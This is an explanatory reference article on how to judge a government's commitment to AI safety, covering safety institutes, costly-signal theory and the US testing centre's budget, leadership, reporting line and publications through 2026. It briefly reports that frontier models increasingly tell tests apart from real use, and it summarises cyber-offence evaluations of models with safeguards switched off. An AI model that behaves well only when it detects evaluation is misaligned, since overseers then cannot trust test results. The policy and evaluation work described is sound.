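# Institutional Signs That a Government Takes AI Safety Seriously

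## Institutional facts, commitment and influence over a model's release

Since November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, governments on several continents have set up public bodies to deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these bodies test AI models and publish some of what they learn. Some also write technical standards, and a few can order a company to change a product or take it off the market. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They usually address the risks that AI could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, or could act on its own in ways people cannot control.

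Having such a body is weak evidence by itself that a government takes AI safety seriously, though ministers like to cite it as proof. It is easy to found an office, name a director and sign a joint statement with other countries. But outsiders can check the body's budget, staff, legal authority, reporting line (the office to which its head answers) and the rank of its head in government. These facts might show that the government is committed. They might also go with real influence over the deployment decision, which covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards a company releases a model, and whether it withdraws one. However, commitment does not guarantee that influence.

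### How a frontier model reaches the public

In most countries, the company that built a model decides whether to deploy it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, describes the steps in fair detail. The company first identifies the severe harms a model could contribute to, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It sorts these into cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes capability tiers for all but manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. Before launch, staff run a large set of evaluations as indirect measures of the danger. If the scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, the company gathers slower evidence, for example by having human experts try to misuse the model. OpenAI treats the result of any single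 attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools may later draw out more.

Staff then assess whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, and OpenAI says company leadership makes the final decision. A board committee can also delay a release until the company has addressed the safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

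Developers usually release a model in stages. They may open it first to selected testers, then to business customers, then to everybody, and may withhold some functions. At launch OpenAI publishes a system card, a document that reports test results and safeguards. Afterwards it monitors use, investigates incidents and decides at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need revision. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

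OpenAI's framework states that the company "may solicit" the views of outside experts, which leaves the choice with the company. Across the industry, outside testers have had anything from no access before release to more than twenty working days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it once was. Tests can still change a release when their results are inconclusive. The same review records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons.

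A government can step in at several points before and after a model's release. During training it can require notice, or it can run evaluations, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. Between training and launch it can test the model at the company's invitation, or make the launch conditional on registration, a licence or a satisfactory test. At launch it can refuse permission or limit who gets access. Later it can demand incident reports, order changes, impose fines or force a withdrawal. Findings are harder to act on a few days before launch, when the company has already planned around the date, or after launch, when people already depend on the product. A withdrawal order has very little effect once a model's weights are openly available.

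A government's power over a model's release does not have to come from an AI law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of 24 countries, counts decisions on AI products by data-protection, consumer-protection and competition authorities as regulatory action. The United States used export controls when it held back frontier models in June 2026. Looking only at the specialised AI body can therefore miss the office that has this power.

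### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, usually without the power to compel companies to act. A regulator is a public body with the legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. News reports often confuse the two, partly because both test models.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is an early survey from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, written when seven jurisdictions had some form of institute. It treated the British, American and Japanese bodies as the "first wave" and found that all three were technical government bodies with a narrow safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They worked on research, standards and international cooperation, and model evaluations were central to that work. At the time, only the British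 institute had published substantial results from tests of actual models. The survey treated the European Union's AI Office separately because it regulates as well as tests.

Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of power had been useful. A small expert body that allocates no budgets and punishes nobody can hire quickly and stay out of political fights. Companies give such a body access even though it cannot compel them, they explained, because a company that refuses may face stricter rules later. If that is right, an institute's influence depends heavily on whether companies believe the government behind it would legislate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, similarly argues that the early institutes cannot compel a pause or impose a sanction, and that their influence rests on political backing and industry cooperation. It also warns that a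 body that needs a company's goodwill to see the company's models has reason not to press for enforcement. Araujo and colleagues share this worry, but add that a public institute is probably harder for one interest group to capture than a body industry runs for itself.

The UK government says its institute tests models before and after deployment and then works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, so the company still decides what happens after a bad test result. Under the 2025 proposal for evaluations during training, a regulator with control over release could withhold authorisation until the developer ran more tests, added mitigations or retrained the model. Britain has not given a regulator that power. In August 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister defended voluntary testing but declined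 to rule out a statute.

Two years after that survey, many countries have bodies to govern AI, but few have controls over it. The World Internet Conference comparison of 24 countries, written by researchers at Renmin University and a Beijing safety institute, uses public evidence up to the end of August 2026. More than half of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for coordination and dedicated regulation of AI, but only about a fifth had them on an indicator that covers licensing, powers of suspension and actual suspensions. A country with a national safety institute and nothing else is placed in the fourth of five tiers for governing bodies, and a country can reach the second-highest tier without an institute. The comparison's main limitation is that it counts a missing public document as a missing arrangement. The researchers caution against reading it as a ranking and publish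 no overall country scores.

### The five facts and how they mislead

Budget means the money a body can spend in a given year. Appropriation acts, parliamentary estimates and audited accounts all give figures for it, and accounts are the best source because they record spending. In the United States, Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorising act permits the programme and may name a sum, and an appropriations act supplies the money. Money that Congress authorises but never appropriates cannot be spent. A budget request is even weaker evidence, since it shows only what the executive asked for.

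Multi-year totals cause more confusion. A government that promises 100 million over seven years spends about 14 million a year, less than one that gives 20 million annually, but its announcement will sound more generous. Araujo and colleagues took most of their funding column from a 2024 table by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The column lists a British total running to 2030 beside an American sum for 2024/2025 and a European set-up payment, so ranking the bodies by it would be a mistake. Crediting an institute with its country's whole AI budget, most of which is industrial policy, overstates the institute's funding; a comparison of institutes on the commentator's site veda.ng gives South Korea as the example. A budget line can also understate an institute's resources, as it may for the British institute, which has priority use of national supercomputers.

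The relevant staffing figure is the number of people now at work, and how many of them are technical staff who can run an evaluation. Annual reports, organisation charts and answers to parliamentary questions give this figure, but job advertisements and hiring targets do not. A body with 60 filled posts and 40 vacancies may well describe itself as an organisation of 100. Secondees from other departments also inflate the count, since they can return to them at short notice. Vacancies may last because public pay is low compared with what AI companies offer, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a major barrier to recruiting technical staff.

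Legal authority is what a statute or regulation lets a body compel, as opposed to what companies allow by agreement. It is the easiest fact to look up, since governments publish their laws, and perhaps the easiest to overrate. A power may start years after the act passes, cover only models above some size, or belong to the minister rather than the body. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how states control AI, points out that a regulator may have strong powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A power that has never been used may deter so well that no case arises, or companies may have concluded that it will never be used. Requests for information, formal warnings and investigations help to tell these cases apart. The World Internet Conference comparison therefore asks for records of action before it counts a rule as implemented.

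A body's reporting line is the office that its head answers to and that its findings pass through. Founding documents and organisation charts show it, though they may show only where the body is housed. Araujo and colleagues describe Japan's institute in one place as under a government council for science and technology and in another as part of an agency of the economy ministry. In their survey, the American institute was in the Commerce Department and the British one was in the department for science and innovation. All three host ministries also exist to help industry grow, so a finding that would delay a profitable release may have to pass through an office with reasons to dislike it. A body's independence in practice can therefore differ from its formal independence, the freedom from political direction that a law grants.

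Rank is how senior the body's head is in government and whether that person has direct access to the head of government. Appointment notices and pay grades show formal seniority, and published ministerial diaries sometimes show access. Titles can mislead, because an envoy or adviser may have direct access to the leader but no staff, and that access often ends when the person leaves.

### Costly signals

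To judge which of these facts should persuade a sceptic, we can use a standard idea in economics that starts from Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant is. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, while a unit of schooling costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker gains by studying (2 − 0.75 = 1.25, against 1 without) and the unproductive worker does not (2 − 1.5 = 0.5, against 1). Schooling sorts the workers even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs more for those who lack the quality the employer wants.

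A costly signal is an act whose costs would deter a government without real commitment from imitating it. The political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to states and distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or promise believable. Sunk costs are costs the leader bears at once, whatever happens next, as when a state mobilises troops. Tied hands are costs the leader bears only on backing down, for example because voters punish a broken commitment. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* later added installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender bears at the start and can partly recover. In Quek's experiments, all four raised credibility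 when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They classed public commitments to test models as tied hands, licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-running verification as installment costs, and more interpretable models as reducible costs. They used the scheme to analyze military AI, governments' talk of "democratic AI" and companies' releases of large language models, and warned that signals are noisy because some are unintentional and companies may weigh the costs differently from governments.

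In an invented example, one government is committed to AI safety and another is not. Outsiders cannot tell which is which and think each is equally likely to be the committed one. A reputation for commitment is worth 10 units to either government, in investment, votes and the goodwill of allies. An announcement takes 1 unit of political effort, and a statute that obliges the government to block unsafe models takes 3. If the government later backs down from the statute to let an unsafe model through, it loses 15 more units through court defeats and lost votes. The committed government sees a 1 in 10 chance that it will ever want to back down, so its expected loss is 1.5 units. The uncommitted government sees an 8 in 10 chance, so its expected loss is 12.

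| Act, if outsiders take it as proof | Committed government | Uncommitted government |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Binding statute | 10 − 3 − 1.5 = 5.5 | 10 − 3 − 12 = −5 |

The committed and uncommitted governments would both make the announcement. Outsiders can work this out, so an announcement leaves their odds at even, the reputation it earns is worth 5 instead of 10, and each government ends up with 4. The committed government can do better by passing the statute, which leaves it with 5.5, while the uncommitted government would lose 5 if it did the same. Outsiders who see the statute can therefore infer commitment, and a government that only makes the announcement now looks worse.

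The result depends on how much a government loses by backing down. If the courts are weak and the press is uninterested, so that backing down loses the government 2 units instead of 15, the uncommitted government would gain 5.4 by passing the same statute (10 − 3 − 1.6). It would therefore pass the statute, which would be no better evidence of commitment than a press release.

A laboratory costs a committed government and an uncommitted one the same, but spending on it can still distinguish them because only the committed government values the findings. Suppose the laboratory costs 12 units, a reputation for taking AI safety seriously is worth 10 to either government, and the findings are worth 6 to the committed one. The committed government would gain 4 and build the laboratory, while the uncommitted one would lose 2 and not build it. If the laboratory cost only 2 units, the uncommitted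 government would gain 8 and build it too. A budget therefore distinguishes the two only when it exceeds the value of the reputation, which outsiders can seldom quantify.

The theory gives a rough ranking of the five facts. Money and staff become sunk costs only once the government has spent the money and hired the people; a pledge is still an announcement. Budgets also resemble Quek's installments because they come up for renewal, so a budget that survives a change of government is better evidence than the sum at the launch. Part of the cost is also reducible, since a government can use a testing laboratory and its staff for other purposes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the mandate of the British institute shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety broadly towards national security. Heavy spending shows that a government is strongly committed to something,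 but AI safety may be only part of it.

A statute ties a government's hands because the government can escape it only by persuading the legislature to repeal it, or by ignoring it and answering in court. The CSET brief instead classes licensing rules as sunk costs, because everyone accounts for them from the start. That is reasonable for the cost of setting up and complying with the rules, but the consequences of backing out matter more for judging a government's commitment. A public pledge, which CSET classes as tied hands, binds only if some audience would punish the government for backing out. An executive arrangement is looser than a statute because the next minister can undo it with a signature. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* uses this argument to ask Congress to authorise the American testing centre in law, as protection against political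 turnover.

Reporting lines and ranks are weak evidence of commitment because they are easy to change, often by memorandum. Joining the international network of safety institutes is easier still. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted before the network's first meeting that its founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. These arrangements can still matter, however. A director who can telephone the prime minister may change a release that a richer and better-staffed body could not influence.

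### Recorded influence

That last possibility is why a government's commitment should be assessed separately from the body's effect on releases. Tran similarly distinguishes between resources and formal arrangements, documented operation, and corrective outcomes that can be traced to a decision. A committed government may fund an excellent laboratory that companies ignore, and a government with no particular interest in safety may stop a model because of a trade dispute or a rivalry with another state. The theory of costly signals helps in assessing commitment, but judging the body's effect requires looking at releases, which this reference does using its own four-grade scale.

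| Grade | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No effect on any release |
| 1 | The company changed its safeguards |
| 2 | The company delayed the release or narrowed it, for instance to fewer users or countries |
| 3 | The government refused the release, or the model came off the market |

A grade requires a record that connects the change to the body: an order, a system card that credits the body's tests, or matching accounts from the company and the government. When a company's own tests or board hold a model back, the government gets no credit. Most claims at grade 1 come from interested parties, since the institute wants to look useful and the company wants to look cooperative. So a specific account of which safeguard changed deserves more weight than a general statement that testing "strengthened" a model.

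The grades measure the size of an effect, not whether it was wise, so a refusal based on poor evidence scores 3 while a quiet repair of a serious flaw scores 1. Frequency also matters, because a body that improves every major release may do more good than a government that once forced a withdrawal by improvised order. The scale will also miss some influence. Companies may fix a weakness before a tester can find it or drop a feature they expect a regulator to refuse, and security findings often stay secret. A grade of 0 therefore means that no effect is on record, though a secretive body may still have had one.

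## The United States testing centre in the Commerce Department

The American government's specialist body for frontier models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. The department set it up in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre tests models that companies submit voluntarily, and it cannot order a company to do anything. Because no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, the executive branch can change its tasks, director and superiors without asking Congress. Between April and November 2026, the executive branch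 changed the director and the superiors more than once.

### What the renamings changed

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming, he complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The written tasks changed less than his speech suggested. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the focus would shift towards the potential of commercial AI systems, while work on safety and vulnerabilities would continue. A few days earlier, the administration had planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute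 to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the outcome as the old core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The centre's duties did change, though. Its new list of tasks, reproduced at the time by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. The Commerce Department also told it to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This gave a testing body a trade promotion role, which is a better fit for the department than for a safety institute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a bigger centre, describes the 2025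 mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments.

The second renaming followed a presidential order that told the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. The new name is therefore not specific to the centre. NIST's general AI topic page, for example, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre's current task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has "SI" where the 2025 text had "AI", and "NIST staff" where that text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The wording on guidelines, coordination with other agencies and foreign regulation is otherwise unchanged. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples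 include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control over an AI system.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 probably changed the centre's role more than either change of name, though it did not change the centre's list of tasks. The order told the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Those agencies also decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The centre's task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI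 was already doing.

### Testing by agreement

The centre has to ask developers for access to unreleased frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since it was called the AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST (2026) explained that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is useful because testers learn little about whether a model can carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the centre convenes.

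NIST also credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements". That would earn a grade of 1 on the scale of recorded influence if a named safeguard could be tied to a named test, but NIST gives no example. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared company disclosures about three recent models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may well have reported problems privately, and classified work would never appear in a system card, but there is little public evidence that its tests changed those three releases.

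The agreements are also easy to lose track of. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new ones, without explanation. Testing continued, according to two people familiar with the centre's role who spoke to Transformer.

The government has a little more leverage where it is the customer. According to NIST's list of the centre's publications, the centre has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI models at the point of purchase. The government can decline to buy a model even if no regulator could block it. This affects which models federal employees use, but the company can still sell the same model to everyone else.

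### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and about two dozen other organisations wrote to congressional appropriations leaders to ask for more. Their letter compared the $10 million with $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. The centre therefore receives less than a fifth of NIST's AI research money and about half of one per cent of its total budget.

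Many accounts give $15 million instead because they include a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that finances agencies' technology projects. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds about $5 million a year. IFP points out that the money predates the CAISI name and was meant for the narrower purpose of developing methods to evaluate models and manage their risks. Unless something has replaced the loan, the centre began fiscal 2027 with a third less money than it had the year before. The British institute's budget is six to eight times as large as the centre's, depending on whether the loan is counted.

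Two bills would give the centre a basis in law and more money. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act passed the House science committee unanimously in June 2026. It provides $20 million a year, the most allowed under a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling the appropriations committee sets. The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It had not been introduced by July and had lost most Democratic support over a clause that would override state AI laws.

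Accounts differ on what happened when supporters tried to raise the $20 million. Transformer's sources said the ceiling stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The bill would authorise the money but not appropriate it.

The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requested $27 million for the centre, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. The administration prepared that request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press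 report carried by ABC News, still gave the allocation as $10 million a year on 8 November, more than a month into the new fiscal year.

The executive branch has money it could move to close the gap without Congress. IFP describes a NIST research account of about $1.1 billion, of which leadership can shift roughly 70 per cent at its discretion. Closing the gap between $10 million and $27 million would take about 2 per cent of that flexible share. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Taking money from NIST's other laboratories would anger people inside the agency, so doing it would be better evidence of commitment than a request to Congress.

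IFP has also estimated the cost of the centre's assigned tasks. A "limited" centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. An "equipped" one, able to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends for it, would need $84 million. The two largest items in the bigger budget are $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. IFP's researchers based these figures on interviews with people at evaluation organisations and a comparison of staffing at similar bodies. The estimates depend on how broadly one reads the Action Plan, whose recommendations do not legally bind agencies. But the administration's request for $27 million is close to the lower figure, so the government and its critics seem to agree that $10 million is too little for even a limited centre.

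### Staff and directors

Press accounts call the centre "small" or "tiny" but give no headcount. The closest figure is Transformer's statement that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. IFP's cost model, which puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year including overheads, allows a rough estimate. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 29, if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors. The real number could be somewhat higher, because support staff cost less and other agencies may lend people for free, but it is very unlikely to be in the hundreds.

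The quality of the staff is less in doubt. Transformer reported that people in the field widely think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It named Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. Keeping such people is difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that month that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre needed money to bring them in for "tours of duty". The Associated Press reported in November that staff had left the centre, without saying how many or who.

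The departures at the top are much better documented. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The Commerce Department then appointed Chris Fall, who was in post by the time of the May agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

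Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Sixteen weeks later the Associated Press found there was still no permanent director.

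If the department intended Fall as a stopgap, his exit is weak evidence of a quarrel over policy. It does suggest that the department saw no urgency in filling the post properly, even while the government was restricting frontier models by export control and writing a new framework for testing them. The arrangement also shows that a leader's rank can be misleading. The acting head is more senior than Burns or Fall because he runs the whole of NIST, but that agency has a budget of $1.85 billion, and the centre gets only the time he has left after running it.

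### Who the centre answers to

The 2025 announcement said that CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST", and formally it still does. But in about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. This became public only in October, when The Information reported it along with a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) carried the main points. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff.

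The organisation chart did not change, so it showed none of this. One clue was that when Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in June to ask about the centre's work, he addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy.

Critics of the move told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the AI industry, in decisions that could affect everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The strongest support for the critics' view is that the White House had removed Burns in the same month as the co-management began, and that Cairncross had been among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews in June. The centre also has little formal independence to lose. The Associated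 Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but no law protects it from instructions.

Others argue that staff who work close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. This is a reasonable point about how the government worked in 2026, when an office several levels down in a department was badly placed to influence those decisions, however good its tests were. According to Transformer, the June decisions on frontier models came out of a contest among people with access to the president, and the centre was only peripheral. Fall was briefed on the technical questions and held meetings with Anthropic, but the centre's evaluations seem to have had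 little effect on the outcome.

The two readings are compatible, because the same move can get the centre's staff heard and take away their freedom to say unwelcome things in public. Most of the facts needed to judge which effect is larger are still missing. A gain in prominence should bring a permanent director, a bigger budget or a release decision that officials attribute to the centre's tests. By early November, the centre had neither a permanent director nor a bigger budget. A loss of independence would show up as altered findings, but nobody has produced an example.

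The new reporting line is also unstable because it depends on individuals. Cairncross left the White House in November, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was to act in his place. Three days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence, and in October he also became the president's "AI czar", coordinating federal work on AI. If oversight of CAISSI stayed with the cyber director's office, the centre now answers in part to the head of the intelligence services. That would give it a very senior patron, but one with many other duties and a professional preference for secrecy.

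### What stopped in June 2026 and what continued

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the 2 June order. The centre would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Budd, a Republican, wrote on 26 June to ask that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible". In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

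Taken literally, that last statement is wrong. The centre's publications from the months on either side of the halt include these:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model |
| 9 June | *The Wall Street Journal reports the halt* |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July | Joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
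| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3, from Z.ai |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task |

The assessments after June are detailed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight system at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited the September assessment alongside their own tests. The centre also kept working on methods, and NIST is accepting comments on the November draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) until February 2027.

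The public did not get a report on a new American frontier model. The most likely explanation is that the halt covered models that companies lend to the centre under their agreements, but not Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. This is an inference, because the public knows of the instruction only through anonymous sources. The halt may instead have covered all models but been brief, ending by mid-July, though that fits less well with the questions from Congress in August.

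American results still appeared as a yardstick. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The assessment's text does not name those models, although the GLM-5.2 report six days earlier named two older ones, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

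The halt may have removed less from public view than the headlines implied, because the centre was already publishing almost no reports on American models before June. Since the 2025 renaming, the assessments of particular models on NIST's list have been of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi systems. The last pre-deployment test listed, a joint exercise with the British institute, dates from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The centre's published assessments therefore favoured Chinese models before the order to stop. That focus fits its assigned task of assessing "adversary" systems and does no harm to American companies. But for a year before the White House intervened, the published record contained almost nothing on whether American models are safe.

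### Whether a small voluntary centre is enough

Hardly anybody defends the figure of $10 million. Kratsios said at the July hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. People do defend having a small, expert body that depends on cooperation.

Budd made this case in his letter, arguing that the centre has become a trusted resource for AI companies because it works with them as a partner. It also belongs to a wider field of researchers and testing organisations, whose work its publications support, and the government can turn to the NSA for classified cyber expertise. A White House spokeswoman similarly called AI policy a "whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing. On this view, a large centre would duplicate work that others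 do better. IFP accepts part of the argument in its budget. It assigns few staff to general capability tests, because industry is already good at them, and expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also expects the staff who build tests to move on to other work once the tests exist. Araujo and colleagues' argument that a body without powers can stay out of political fights also supports Budd's case.

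The events of 2026 count against that last claim. Although CAISI had no power over any company and a tiny budget, the White House removed its director, restricted its publications and took over its management. Its small size may have made this easier, since few people outside the field would notice. Writing the centre into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act proposes, would make such interference harder.

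A small staff also limits what a cooperative centre can do. Producing a standard test score takes little work, but IFP points out that finding a model's highest ability requires repeated experiments with the software around it, and that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem. A few dozen people cannot do this for every important American and Chinese release in the weeks before launch. The British institute is also voluntary but much larger, so a government can have a cooperative centre with more capacity.

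More money would not solve the centre's harder problem, which is that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer put it. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expected that with the $20 million bill the centre could do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The same bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The draft Great American AI Act goes further, making the centre responsible for licensing and overseeing independent auditors of AI models and requiring frontier companies to use one, but the companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

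## The United States decisions to hold back frontier models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government forced one company to take a frontier model off the market and persuaded another to narrow a launch. Congress had passed no licensing law for AI, and the president had just signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme. The Commerce Department, the testing centre's parent agency, used export law to force the withdrawal.

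### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It is mainly a cybersecurity order. Under section 2, agencies had 30 days to act to defend government networks, and the Treasury Secretary had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would find software flaws and distribute fixes.

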